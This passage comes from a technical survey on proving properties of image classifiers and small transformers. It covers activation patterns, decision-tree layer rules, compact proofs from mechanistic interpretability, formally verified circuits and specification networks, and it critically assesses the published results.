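for every x that follows Pᵢ and every j ≠ i, sᵢ(x) > sⱼ(x)

*Non-ambiguity* means that no input follows the patterns of two digits:

for every x and all i ≠ j, if x follows Pᵢ, then x does not follow Pⱼ

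In both formulas x can be any array of pixel values, including random static. Some cases of non-ambiguity need no verifier. If P₁ requires a neuron to fire and P₇ requires it to be silent, no input can follow both. In the remaining cases, Geng and colleagues used the verifier Marabou to search for an input that follows both patterns.

The conditions that narrow the claim also make it easier to prove, because the verifier never has to split on a neuron that the pattern fixes. A pattern of 751 neurons leaves only about a quarter of this network's 1,024 neurons unfixed.

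Pattern robustness for all ten digits would imply non-ambiguity, since the network would have to give two labels to any input that followed two patterns. Non-ambiguity does not imply pattern robustness, because even if no input follows two patterns, some inputs that follow one pattern may get a wrong label.

### The results of 2023

At δ = 0.99, Marabou proved pattern robustness for the digit 1, so every array of pixel values that follows the pattern gets the label 1. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) follow it. Marabou also proved non-ambiguity for every pair of digits. This was a large step from the 0% achieved with local robustness, and Geng and colleagues believed that nobody had formally verified a significant share of unseen test images before.

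The abstract's description of the result as "recalling 84% of the data on MNIST" is too generous. The figure is for the digit 1 alone, which makes up about a ninth of the test set, and it is the highest for any digit. For the digit 8, 71% of the test images follow the pattern. Geng and colleagues report no proof over the whole input space for any digit other than 1, and their own experiments rule one out for the digit 9. Within a distance of 0.3 of an image of a 9, Marabou found an input that follows the pattern for 9 but scores at least as high for 4 as for 9. Because of non-ambiguity, that input does not follow the pattern for 4, but this does not correct the label.

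At δ = 1 the patterns are too loose. For every pair of digits, one can construct an input that follows both patterns, so at most one of the ten patterns could be robust. The pattern for 1 is not robust, because some inputs near the example image follow it but score another digit at least as high as the digit 1.

Geng and colleagues also combined patterns with pixel regions, requiring the correct label only for inputs that lie within ε of a given image and follow the pattern. They tested this on seven MNIST images for which the competition's problems had known counterexamples. At δ = 0.99, all seven claims became provable for ε = 0.05 and six for ε = 0.3, because the pattern excluded the counterexamples.

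The evidence for photographs is much more limited. The CIFAR-10 experiment used a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLU neurons. There was no pattern at δ = 1, presumably because no neuron behaved identically for every training photograph of a class, so the regularity the method relies on is weaker here than for digits. The experiment tested seven photographs, each against only one rival label, the next in the dataset's list. At ε = 0.012, or about 3 steps per pixel value, Marabou proved four of the seven claims with δ = 0.99 and six with δ = 0.9. At ε = 0.12, it proved none with δ = 0.99 and three with δ = 0.9.

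One of the seven photographs is labelled "truck". Since "truck" is last in the list, its rival was "airplane", the first, so the experiment did not test whether the network could confuse the truck with an automobile. Even the claim about airplanes was false for ε = 0.024 at every δ tested. The claim about the one photograph labelled "automobile", whose rival was "bird", was false at every setting.

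Geng and colleagues do not report how many CIFAR-10 photographs follow these patterns, and the proofs mean little without that number. On MNIST at δ = 0.9, only 8% of the test images follow the pattern for their own digit. They point out that raising ε from 0.012 to 0.12 makes the region 10³⁰⁷² times as large. But nearly all of this volume is random noise that no camera would record, so a proof could cover an enormous region that contains no photographs of trucks.

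The claims grew slightly stronger between the two versions of the paper. The preprint calls the pattern for 1 a "candidate machine-checkable definition" of the digit, "to some extent". In the version for the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, "candidate" has become "reasonable", although the tables of results are the same. In a new paragraph, Geng and colleagues say that a large pixel region contains "both garbage and good images". If a counterexample is a good image, they blame the network. If it is garbage, they would refine the pattern. This is sensible advice, but somebody has to look at the counterexample and decide which it is, because a machine can check whether an image follows the definition but not whether the definition is right.

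### What the proof covers and what the test set covers

An argument that the network labels 1s correctly would need two steps. Images of a 1 follow the pattern, and whatever follows the pattern gets the label 1. Marabou proved the second. The evidence for the first is a count of test images, which Geng and colleagues give for all ten digits and four values of δ. Added up over the digits, the counts are:

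| δ | Test images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, non-ambiguity ensures that no image is counted twice, so 2,161 of the 10,000 test images follow no pattern. The network may well label most of them correctly, but the method does not guarantee this because its proofs do not apply to them.

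The 24 images that follow another digit's pattern pose a different problem. If the pattern for 1 is robust, the network will give the label 1 to any 7 that follows it, so the proof guarantees a mistake. Geng and colleagues print several such images and blame the human labels, as they do for the 7 mentioned in the first section.

That 7 doesn't quite match the paper's table. According to the caption, it follows the verified pattern for 1 (the one at δ = 0.99), but in the table no images of other digits follow that pattern. Either the image follows the looser pattern at δ = 1, which eight images of other digits follow, or it comes from a different network.

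None of the 8,865 test images of other digits followed the pattern for 1, which is encouraging. By the usual statistical rule, though, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,000, and that bound applies only to images like those in MNIST. The test images come from the same collection as the training images, so the result is weak evidence about digits from other pens, scanners or writers.

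An engineer who wants to know how often the network mislabels a 1 can count the wrong labels on the 1,135 test images. This gives the exact error rate on the test set and requires no proof. The proof shows only that this rate is at most 15.5%, because the network never mislabels images that follow the pattern, and 176 of the test images don't follow it.

The proof is no more informative about a single new image. Checking whether the image follows the pattern requires running it through the network, which already gives the label. Following the pattern may still be a sign that the label is correct, and some run-time monitors use patterns this way. The evidence for that use is the ratio of 7,815 to 24, which comes from testing.

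A proof is useful when it covers a set of inputs that is too large to test one by one and that matters for some independent reason. The set of inputs that follow the pattern is large, but it matters only if it matches the set of images of 1s. Defenders of this view can answer that every specification has to be linked to the world somehow, and that a measured link covering 84% of the images of a digit is better than a pixel region that covers none. That is a fair reply, but it means the guarantee for objects can never be stronger than the measurement.

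### Shorter patterns cover more images

If the proof doesn't require all 751 neurons, dropping some would let more images match the pattern. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* searches for *minimal* patterns, which a verifier can prove robust but no longer could if any neuron were removed.

The simplest method, called Coarsen, starts from the mined pattern and goes through its neurons one at a time, removing each neuron's condition and running the verifier. If the proof fails, it restores the condition. One pass is enough, because a proof that fails without a condition would also fail later, when the pattern has fewer conditions.

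In the small network, the score for label 1 is C − D, where C = ReLU(0.5A − 0.2B) and D = ReLU(−0.5A + 0.1B). The pattern "A fires, B is silent, C fires, D is silent" guarantees label 1. Coarsen can free A and then B, because label 1 is still guaranteed as long as C fires and D is silent. It cannot free C, since C and D could then both be zero and the scores would tie. It can free D, because C fires only if 0.5A is greater than 0.2B, and the weighted input of D is then zero or less. This leaves only the condition "C fires".

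If Coarsen tries C and D first, it ends up with "A fires and B is silent". This pattern is also minimal, but it covers fewer inputs. For example, it excludes (1, 0), which makes both B and C fire. So a minimal pattern is not necessarily the shortest or most general.

On MNIST the gains are large. For the digit 0, the paper compares the mined pattern with three ways of shortening it:

| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Verifier runs | Test images of 0 that follow it |
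|---|---|---|---|
| Mined pattern, δ = 0.99 | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| Free one neuron at a time (Coarsen) | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| Free random groups of neurons (StochCoarsen) | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| Keep neurons that exclude known counterexamples (OptAdvPrune) | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

The results for the digits 1 and 4 are similar, but these figures call for some caution. For the digit 1, the paper reports 70% coverage for the mined pattern, while Geng and colleagues had reported 84% for the same method and the same δ. A verifier run that took more than five minutes counted as a failure, so some of the 480 neurons may be unnecessary. The paper also accepts two kinds of proof, one over all inputs and one only within a pixel region, and its account of the MNIST experiment does not specify which kind these figures rely on.

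The small network shows a bigger difficulty. It answers 1 whenever C fires and never when C is silent, because the score for label 1 is then zero or less. The minimal pattern "C fires" is therefore equivalent to "the network answers 1". Larger networks could have a similar problem. A robust pattern can contain only inputs that the network gives the pattern's label, so the largest possible robust region is the set of all inputs that get that label, including inputs the network misclassifies. Each neuron that Coarsen frees expands the pattern towards that set.

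Coverage of 98.8% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because coverage would also be high if the pattern had become a restatement of the label. Counting the images of other digits that follow the shortened pattern would show whether this had happened. Freeing neurons can only raise that number, and the paper does not report it.

The paper also measured coverage on the aircraft collision-avoidance network, whose inputs have known meanings. For one kind of head-on encounter, it measured how much of the set of situations that call for the advice "weak left" boxes and patterns each covered. Pixel-style boxes around three reference points covered 4% of the set. A single pattern mined from the whole set covered 26%, and shortening it raised this to 32%, which still left out about two-thirds of the set.

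### Why VGG-19 got an estimate and no proof

The same paper applies the idea to VGG-19, a large classifier that sorts ordinary photographs into 1,000 classes. It considers only five of the classes and only the last, fully connected layers, which have 8,192 neurons. Coarsen would need a verifier run for every neuron in the pattern, and even one run was infeasible. Verifiers have since solved problems about the similar network VGG16, but those problems concern bounded changes to one photograph. A pattern in the last layers lets the entire image vary, along with every neuron in the earlier layers.

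OptAdvPrune produces an estimate with less computation. It uses adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that cause the network to misclassify them. If the pattern requires a neuron to fire and that neuron is silent for an adversarial example, the neuron helps exclude the example from the pattern. OptAdvPrune keeps all such neurons and drops the rest. A verifier can then check the result for a small network, but this was not done for VGG-19.

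The researchers tested the estimated patterns against adversarial attacks. About 40% of the training photographs of a class follow its pattern. For each correctly labelled photograph that did, they generated 100 adversarial examples by each of two methods. None of these examples followed the pattern.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. OptAdvPrune selects neurons for their ability to exclude adversarial examples, and the researchers used the same two attack methods to select the neurons and to test the pattern, so the selection partly ensured the result. The attacks also tried only to change the label, whereas a counterexample to the pattern must also leave hundreds of chosen neurons as they were. An attack designed to do both would have been a much harder test.

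### Layer rules from decision trees

A pattern that spans several layers is hard to prove partly because the proof has to follow the image through the whole network. A layer rule starts later, at the output of one chosen layer. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues proposed finding such rules by learning a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer.

They illustrate this with five inputs to the small network. For (0, −1) and (1, −1), A fires, B is silent and the label is 1. For (0, 1), A is silent, B fires and the label is 2. For (1, 0) and (4, 3), A and B both fire, but the labels are 1 and 2 respectively. The tree first splits on whether A fires, then on whether B does. Inputs with A firing and B silent all have label 1, so this path through the tree becomes a rule. The path on which both fire has mixed labels, so the method discards it.

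A rule obtained in this way is only a conjecture that fits the examples. For this one, the first section gave the proof.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turned the method into a public tool that runs the network, learns the tree, tests each rule on held-out images and calls Marabou. The rules can also contain numerical thresholds, such as "the output of this neuron is at most 5.02".

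Prophecy first tries to prove a rule only for inputs inside a *bounding box*. To build the box, it takes the training images that satisfy the rule and records the lowest and highest value of each pixel and of each neuron in the layer. If the proof fails, the tool fixes the layer's outputs to those of a single training image and tries again. If that also fails, it fixes the pixels to that image as well. This last attempt always succeeds because it only confirms the label of one known image, which is a test and not a general proof. How much a proved rule shows therefore depends on the stage at which Prophecy proved it.

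On an MNIST network, the tool proved a rule for the digit 5 at the first stage, in 15 seconds. The rule was supported by 4,332 training images, and 78% of the held-out images of a 5 satisfied it. All the held-out images that satisfied it were correctly labeled 5s. These percentages count all images that satisfy the rule's conditions, including any outside the box that the proof covers.

The proof was quick because the rule leaves little to prove, which also reduces the proof's value. The rule concerns the last layer, whose ten neurons appear to be the scores of the ten labels. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6, the score for 0 to be at most 888.6, the score for 1 to be at most 1,237, and so on. These thresholds alone ensure that 5 outscores every other digit except 9, whose score may be as high as 2,664, so only that comparison needs a proof. The rule is close to a statement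 that the label is 5 when the score for 5 is the highest. In 2019 Gopinath and colleagues had themselves warned that a layer too near the output gives "uninteresting" rules.

The tool did less well one layer earlier. A rule for the digit 2, based on which of 32 hidden neurons fire, was satisfied by 917 training images and 18% of the held-out images of a 2. Marabou proved that the network never scores any digit from 4 to 9 above 2 for inputs in the bounding box that satisfy the rule, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. The whole attempt took 20 minutes. About 95% of the held-out images that satisfied the rule were 2s that the network had labelled correctly.

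A partial result like this can still be useful, because not all mistakes are equally dangerous. In the truck example, a proof that excludes only "car" would be enough. But the two rules for digits suggest that rules near the output are easy to prove and nearly trivial, while rules about earlier layers could be more informative but cover fewer images and take longer to prove.

### Proof by parts

Layer rules are most useful as the middle of a longer proof. Suppose A is a condition on the input, σ a condition on one layer, and B the desired output. If every input that satisfies A also satisfies σ, and every input that satisfies σ produces B, then A guarantees B. A verifier can prove the two halves separately, and each involves only part of the network or starts from neurons that σ has already fixed.

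In 2019 Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a network for avoiding aircraft collisions. The condition A was a set of intervals for distance, angles and speeds, and B was the advice "clear of conflict". A direct proof took 31 minutes. They learned a rule σ for the fifth layer, but they could prove it only after fixing 48 of that layer's 50 neurons. Proving that σ leads to B then took 5 minutes and proving that A leads to σ took 2, for a total of 7 minutes.

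Two other safety properties were harder to prove, because no single rule covered all the known inputs that satisfied A. They split the work into many smaller proofs and ran these in parallel. For one of the properties, a direct proof had not finished after 12 hours, but the smaller proofs succeeded, and the longest took 2 hours and 10 minutes. The total computing time for the smaller proofs may have been much longer.

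Dingliwal and colleagues used the same principle with a different middle step. On MNIST, they enlarged the region around one image so that it covered 397 training images instead of 343. This gain is tiny compared with the thousands of training images that a layer rule can cover.

For aircraft, a verifier can prove both that A leads to σ and that σ leads to B, because A is a formula. For trucks, A would be "x shows a truck", which is not a formula, so a verifier can prove that σ leads to B but can't attempt to prove that A leads to σ. The method needs a condition on images that a verifier can process and that people have reason to believe truck images satisfy.

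A pixel region around a photograph is one such condition. Proof by parts could then save time, because the same proof that σ implies the label could be reused for many photographs, but it would still establish only local robustness. A second network that recognises trucks could supply a broader condition, as in the third view.

Without such a condition, one can still look for neurons whose behaviour correlates with correct labels and hope that the relation holds for new images. Gopinath and colleagues did this with CLIP, a large model that compares images with captions, which they used to tell cars from trucks. CLIP labelled 98.1% of 5,173 images correctly. For all 97 images it got wrong and 400 it got right, they recorded 263,168 numbers per image from a layer in the middle of the model. They then used Prophecy to learn rules for when CLIP's answer is correct.

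The main rule for correct answers fitted the training images perfectly because the tool keeps only paths without exceptions. On held-out images, the rule gave no information about whether an answer was correct. The reported percentages imply that 103 of the 149 held-out images satisfied the rule and that CLIP classified 69 of those correctly, or 67%, the same rate as for all 149 images (100 correct). The failure is unsurprising, because with fewer than 350 training images and over a quarter of a million numbers to choose from, some numbers will separate right answers from wrong ones by chance.

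A second experiment distinguished cars from trucks as well as right answers from wrong ones, and this time the rules carried some information. Of the 46 held-out images that satisfied the rule for correctly labelled trucks, 27 (59%) were correctly labelled trucks, compared with 34% of all held-out images. Gopinath and colleagues think the CLIP rules "show potential", but they did not prove any of them. A proof would not have made the truck rule reliable, because 19 of the 46 images that satisfied it were not trucks that CLIP had labelled correctly.

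## Second view: an understood circuit can carry a proof

Researchers who hold the second view look for the mechanism behind a network's answer, rather than for numbers inside the network that happen to correlate with correct labels, as in the CLIP experiments. If people know how a network gets from wheels and a cargo box to "truck", they can tell a verifier which few quantities matter, and the proof can be shorter. They may also settle for a conditional theorem of the form "if feature A is present, then feature B is present". A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, with one neuron or several together.

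One line of algebra explains Bollig's network for computing the larger of two numbers, which shows the appeal of this view. It is less obvious that the same approach can work for a trained network.

### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has a single *attention head*, a component that gives each of the four numbers a weight and passes on the weighted mix. On average, the transformers answered 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs correctly.

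They then reverse-engineered one copy, a kind of work called mechanistic interpretability. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates the mix, and the head copies whichever number dominates. The rest of the network contributes little. Measurements on the other 150 copies matched this description.

Gross and colleagues prove a lower bound on accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs. The simplest proof runs the network on every input. A shorter proof uses the network's structure to show that correct answers on some inputs guarantee correct answers on others. For example, if the network answers correctly on every input made up of only 20, a final 5 and copies of either 3 or 8, then it also answers correctly on 3, 8, 20, 5. It is therefore enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs also rely on how the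 head assigns weight to numbers and copies them. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, and the table shows five of them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Rely on how the head weights and copies numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
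| Simplify two parts of the network further, with cruder error bounds | 2²² | 0.0003% |

The proof in the second row is about four million times shorter than the one in the first, and its guarantee is less than 5 percentage points lower. The proof in the third row is only another 16 times shorter, but its guarantee drops a further 25 points. The guarantee drops because the explanation is only approximately right, and a proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

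The averaging trick shows how understanding can recover some of this loss. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z), where f is y, g is −y, and y lies between 0 and 10, so the sum is always 0. Minimising the two parts separately gives 0 − 10 = −10, because f is smallest at y = 0 and g at y = 10. But someone who knows that g hardly depends on z can move its average over z into the first part, which removes the error. Using this one fact doubled the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with the same amount of computation, which is good evidence for the second view.

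This evidence, however, comes from a task where a formula, "the largest of four numbers", gives the right answer, so the proof can compare the network with the truth. For photographs, a person has to supply the labels, and the first row of the table is then an ordinary test. As with the test images of a 1, that test already gives the exact accuracy, and a compact proof could only give a lower number. The method is useful when there are too many inputs to run but the right answer to each is known.

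### Why the bounds collapse in larger networks

Gross and colleagues had trouble even with a single attention head. Its weights are the product of several tables of numbers, each consisting of a simple main part plus a small remainder that looks like noise. When they simplified each table separately and assumed the remainders combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless. In practice the noise mostly cancels, but there may be no short explanation of why. The researchers suggest that future work could reason about the typical case instead, as supporters of the fourth view do.

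Their proofs also took a lot of handwork, since each new task needed a new one. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how a *crosscoder* could supply the proof automatically. This is a second network, trained to rewrite the outputs of many layers at once as a combination of a few features. Suppose the features are off by at most e at one layer, and the next layer can stretch any difference by a factor of at most K. The error at the next layer is then at most

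K·e + t

where t is the error that arises in predicting the new layer from the features. With K = 2 and t = 0.01 at every layer, the bound reaches 10.2 after ten layers and about 10,500 after twenty.

This is roughly what happens in a language model with 33 million parameters, where the bound is informative for a single layer of neurons but not for the whole model. Part of t arises because several features act on the same neuron, and a ReLU applied to a sum is not the sum of the ReLUs. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of what reaches a neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised this share to 80% but increased its reconstruction error by 20%. This is progress on t, but K is still a problem.

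*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, which may be a more realistic use for now. A better explanation should give a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

### From one feature to the next

A conditional guarantee avoids some of this, because it doesn't have to begin at the pixels. It has the form

for every x in Z, if a(x) ≥ s, then b(x) ≥ t

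where a and b measure how strongly features A and B are present, s and t are thresholds, and Z is a set of inputs. The connection facts of the first section are the case in which the features are single neurons.

Like the proofs by parts in the previous section, such guarantees chain without loss. They can chain over any number of layers because each proof starts afresh from a threshold. Proving each link is still the hard part, since other neurons can cancel what A contributes. Understanding the circuit would help if it explained which neurons can cancel it, and when.

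One can also ask for links that usually hold. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, treat an explanation as a program, written in human terms, that runs alongside the network step by step. One function translates the network's numbers into features, and another translates features back into numbers. They call the explanation valid if four axioms hold, each with a probability of at least 1 − ε for inputs from a chosen distribution:

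- if the program runs from the input up to any step, its features match the ones in the network at that step;
- if the program receives the network's features at one step, it correctly predicts the features at the next;
- if the program replaces all of the network's steps up to some point, the final output stays the same;
- if the program replaces any single step, the final output stays the same.

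The axiom about predicting the next step is the statistical version of "given A, B". Unlike with universal links, errors can add up along a chain of statistical ones. If each of n steps fails on at most a share ε of the inputs, the whole chain can fail on up to nε of them. With twenty steps that each fail on 5% of inputs, the chain could fail on every input, which is why Palumbo and colleagues also test the chain from the input onwards.

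Their new case study is a small transformer that reads ten conditions such as "x₁ or not x₂" and decides whether they can all be true together. They concluded that it first parses the conditions and then in effect tries all 32 ways of setting the five variables. They check the axioms by counting violations on test inputs and computing a confidence interval for ε. The result is therefore an estimate for one distribution of inputs, with no guarantee about any particular input. For similar claims, Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers confidence intervals that remain valid when a researcher chooses new tests based on earlier ones.

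The test inputs don't need labels. This is convenient, but it also means that an explanation can satisfy all four axioms perfectly for a network that gets every answer wrong.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) attempts a stronger proof about language models. People usually read features off a replacement network trained to imitate part of the model. Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound the gap between the replacement and the original across a region around a sentence, which includes versions of the sentence with synonyms swapped in. For one layer of GPT-2, special training reduced the proven gap by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of a sentence's twenty strongest features provably stayed in the top twenty throughout the region. This may be partly because the model itself is sensitive to synonyms. Replacing one word with a synonym changed its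 next-word prediction in 21% of the altered sentences. Verifiers also cannot yet track a set of sentences through all the earlier layers, so Ladner and Althoff built the region directly at the layer they studied, from the values that altered sentences produced there.

### Circuits that provably agree with their network

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Hadad, Katz and Bassan, is the most direct work on circuits in image classifiers. Researchers usually test a circuit by keeping its components, setting all the others to fixed values such as zero (called *patching*), and checking on some images whether the output stays about the same.

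The small network from the first section shows why checking a circuit on a few images is not enough. The network's score for label 1 is C − D. The circuit consists of A, C and D, with B set to zero. For the input (1, −1), B is already zero in the network, so the circuit and the network both give a score of 1. If each number in that input may change by up to 0.1, B can reach 0.2 and the scores can differ by 0.04. For the input (4, 3), the network's score is −0.2 and the circuit's is 0.5, so they give different labels.

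Hadad, Katz and Bassan have a verifier check whole regions. They copy the circuit, place the copy beside the full network, feed both the same input, and treat the pair as one larger network. Athavale and colleagues used two copies of a network in much the same way to compare pairs of inputs. A circuit is *input-robust* if

for every z in Z, ‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

where f_C and f_G are the scores of the circuit and the network, Z is a union of small regions around chosen images, and δ is the permitted difference. In the example, the circuit is input-robust around (1, −1) for δ = 0.04.

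They also vary the patching. A circuit is *patching-robust* if its scores for each chosen image stay within δ of the network's when the other components take the values they have for any input in Z. Here the paired network has two separate inputs, one for the image that the circuit processes and one for the image that supplies the other components' values.

To find a circuit, they start from the whole network and try removing one component at a time. The components are single neurons for MNIST and *filters*, groups of neurons that apply the same weights across the image, for the other datasets. If the verifier can still prove agreement without a component, they leave it out. For comparison, they run the same search but check agreement on sampled inputs instead of proving it, then measure how many of the resulting circuits agree with the network throughout the region.

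| Dataset | Circuit size, sampled | Circuit size, proved | Sampled circuits that were input-robust | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Camera images from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The sampled search took less than a second in each case. When the patching varied, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zeros were robust, and 33% to 63% of those found with average values were. All of the proved circuits were robust, which the search guarantees by keeping any component whose removal the verifier cannot justify. Surprisingly, one to three extra components were usually enough to turn a circuit that probably fails somewhere in the region into one proved to be robust throughout it.

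### Four meanings of "minimal"

Small circuits are easier to understand, so researchers want to know that nothing in a circuit is unnecessary. Hadad, Katz and Bassan distinguish four versions of this property, using a toy network with inputs x₁ and x₂ that are each 0 or 1. Its six components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₂ and 0, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. The network adds them up, and the sum is always x₂.

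- The first five components form a *quasi-minimal* circuit. They give the right sum, and at least one of them (the first) is indispensable.
- The first three are *locally minimal*, because removing any one of them breaks the circuit. Removing the second and third together does no harm, since they cancel.
- The second and fourth are *subset-minimal*. No group of components can go.
- The first alone is *cardinally minimal*, as no smaller circuit works.

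The stronger versions take more work. For a network with n components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes a number of proofs that grows with the logarithm of n, and finding a locally minimal one takes up to about n². In the previous section, Coarsen needed only one pass through the neurons because adding a condition to a pattern never invalidates a proof. Adding a component to a circuit can invalidate one. In the toy network, for example, the first component works alone but not together with the second. Hadad, Katz and Bassan show that one pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if the circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust and the patching values satisfy certain conditions.

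The example also shows that two quite different circuits can compute the same thing, so even a subset-minimal circuit need not be *the* mechanism.

### Circuits that survive a change of examples

A circuit for trucks also depends on which photographs of trucks the researchers used to find it. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) give a guarantee about this dependence. They start with 50 photographs of one ImageNet class and draw 1,000 random subsets, including each photograph with a probability of 40%. They run an existing circuit-finding method on every subset and keep a component only if the method reliably chooses it more than 95% of the time.

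The guarantee follows from simple counting. Replacing one photograph can only affect the subsets that contain it, which are 40% of all subsets. A component chosen more than 95% of the time would therefore still be chosen more than 55% of the time, which is a majority. Replacing two photographs could affect 64% of the subsets, and the majority would no longer be safe. In general, the number of changes that the guarantee covers is

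r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

where τ is the required share of votes and p the probability of dropping a photograph. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1. With 1,000 photographs per class, one can drop 99% of them each time and reach r = 59. Because the shares come from random samples, the guarantee holds with a confidence of 99.9%.

Anani and colleagues overstate their theorem when they write that the certified circuit stays the same after the change. Their proof only shows that the majority vote on each certified component stays the same. Suppose every subset selects some neuron at first, but the method drops that neuron whenever the new photograph is present. If the share of subsets that select it falls to 60%, the neuron keeps its majority but misses the 95% threshold, so a second run would leave it out.

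The method takes about 2.4 seconds per class and works on full-size networks such as ResNet-101, which the paired proofs cannot handle. In the reported tests, with the other components set to zero, certified circuits labelled 95% of the ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. On ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen because classifiers mislabel them, the figures were 94%, 60% and 7%.

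These scores don't show that the circuits recognise objects better than the network does, because Anani and colleagues test each circuit only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that labelled every image "African crocodile" would score 100%, and removing the neurons that support other answers makes a circuit more likely to behave this way. The results on ImageNet-O suggest that this is happening. Anani and colleagues describe ImageNet-O as showing only objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so no label a circuit gives there can be right. Certified circuits score 98% on it and the full network 81%, and if the description is accurate, these are rates of false alarms. A fair test would also count how often the crocodile circuit labels photographs of other things "African crocodile".

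### Agreement with the network and the truth about trucks

None of these guarantees for image classifiers is about what is in the image. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a truck "car". A circuit that provably agrees with the classifier on that photograph and images close to it will probably label the truck "car" too, and the proof will still be valid. In the extreme case where the circuit is the whole network, it agrees with the network on every input, including those the network gets wrong.

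A circuit can still support a proof about the network's labels. If each of its scores is within δ of the network's, and its score for "truck" beats its score for "car" by more than 2δ, then the network also scores "truck" above "car". But to establish that the scores are this close, the verifier had to process the full network and a copy of the circuit together. Proving the ranking directly for the network in that region would have been a smaller problem. The circuit saves work only if people understand it well enough to replace part of the calculation, as Gross and colleagues did, and a list of 19 filters doesn't provide that understanding. So far, proofs have used such understanding only for toy tasks, not for image classifiers.

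Defenders reply, with good reason, that a claim about every input in a limited set is still useful. On the aircraft images, more than nine in ten circuits that had passed a check on samples failed somewhere in a small region around those samples. An engineer who used such a circuit to debug the network, or to decide which neurons to monitor, would be working from a false description. A proof prevents that error within the region without needing a definition of a truck.

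When the right answer has a definition, proofs can establish more over a limited domain. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proved that a circuit with three connections in a language model the size of GPT-2 chooses correctly between a single and a double closing quotation mark for all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. The choice also stays the same under any change of up to 0.01 in each number of the model's last internal state. The checks took 67 seconds. Somani had to rebuild the model for the proof, replacing an attention head with a short program and removing a kind of operation that is hard to verify, so the theorem is about the rebuilt version. For a similar task with brackets, the only exact circuit contained all 144 attention heads.

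Somani could prove the answers correct because a few lines of code determine which quotation mark closes a quotation. The corresponding code for trucks would be the formula T(x), which nobody knows how to write.

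## Third view: claims about objects need a second model

Nobody knows how to write the formula T(x), but engineers can train a network that approximates it. Supporters of the third view argue that the meaning of "truck" must come from outside the network being tested, because that network's neurons show only how it responds to an image. They use a second model to identify what is in the image and write the specification as a relation between the two models.

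Proposals differ over how separate the second model should be from the classifier. A network that starts from the pixels is the most independent, but a verifier has to process two whole networks. A small model that reads one of the classifier's layers takes far less computation to verify, but it can only find information that the classifier has kept.

### A detector in place of a formula

Xie and colleagues call the second model a *specification network*. In their main example, a network f steers a car by choosing "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate", and a network g outputs "yes" if it detects a stop sign in the picture. The requirement that the car slows down for stop signs becomes

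if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

A verifier searches for a picture x for which g outputs "yes" and f outputs some other command. It treats f and g as one larger network with a shared input, much like the paired networks in the previous sections. Marabou could not handle more than one network at the time, so Xie and colleagues had to modify it. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the standard file format for specifications had the same limit.

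Xie and colleagues also use a specification network that does not recognise objects. It is an *autoencoder*, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder reconstructs images well if they resemble its training data, so a specification can exclude any image whose reconstruction differs too much from the original. This partly substitutes for a definition of realistic images. Without the autoencoder, the counterexamples on MNIST were often random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. Xie and colleagues found the counterexamples much more meaningful when they added it.

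The verifier checked the specification "if g detects class c, then f gives the label c" on ten MNIST digits and ten German traffic signs, with five pairs of networks for each. On the digits, it ran out of time once and found a counterexample in all the remaining cases. On the traffic signs, it proved the specification every time.

The traffic-sign result is probably worthless, even though it sounds much better. Xie and colleagues believe that g never detected its sign, because they had shrunk the images to 16 by 16 pixels. If so, the condition "g(x) = yes" was false for every x, and the specification was *vacuously true*, meaning that it held for any f. A verifier can check for this by searching for any input that makes g output "yes", but that input might be random static. Counting how many photographs of the sign g detects is a better check.

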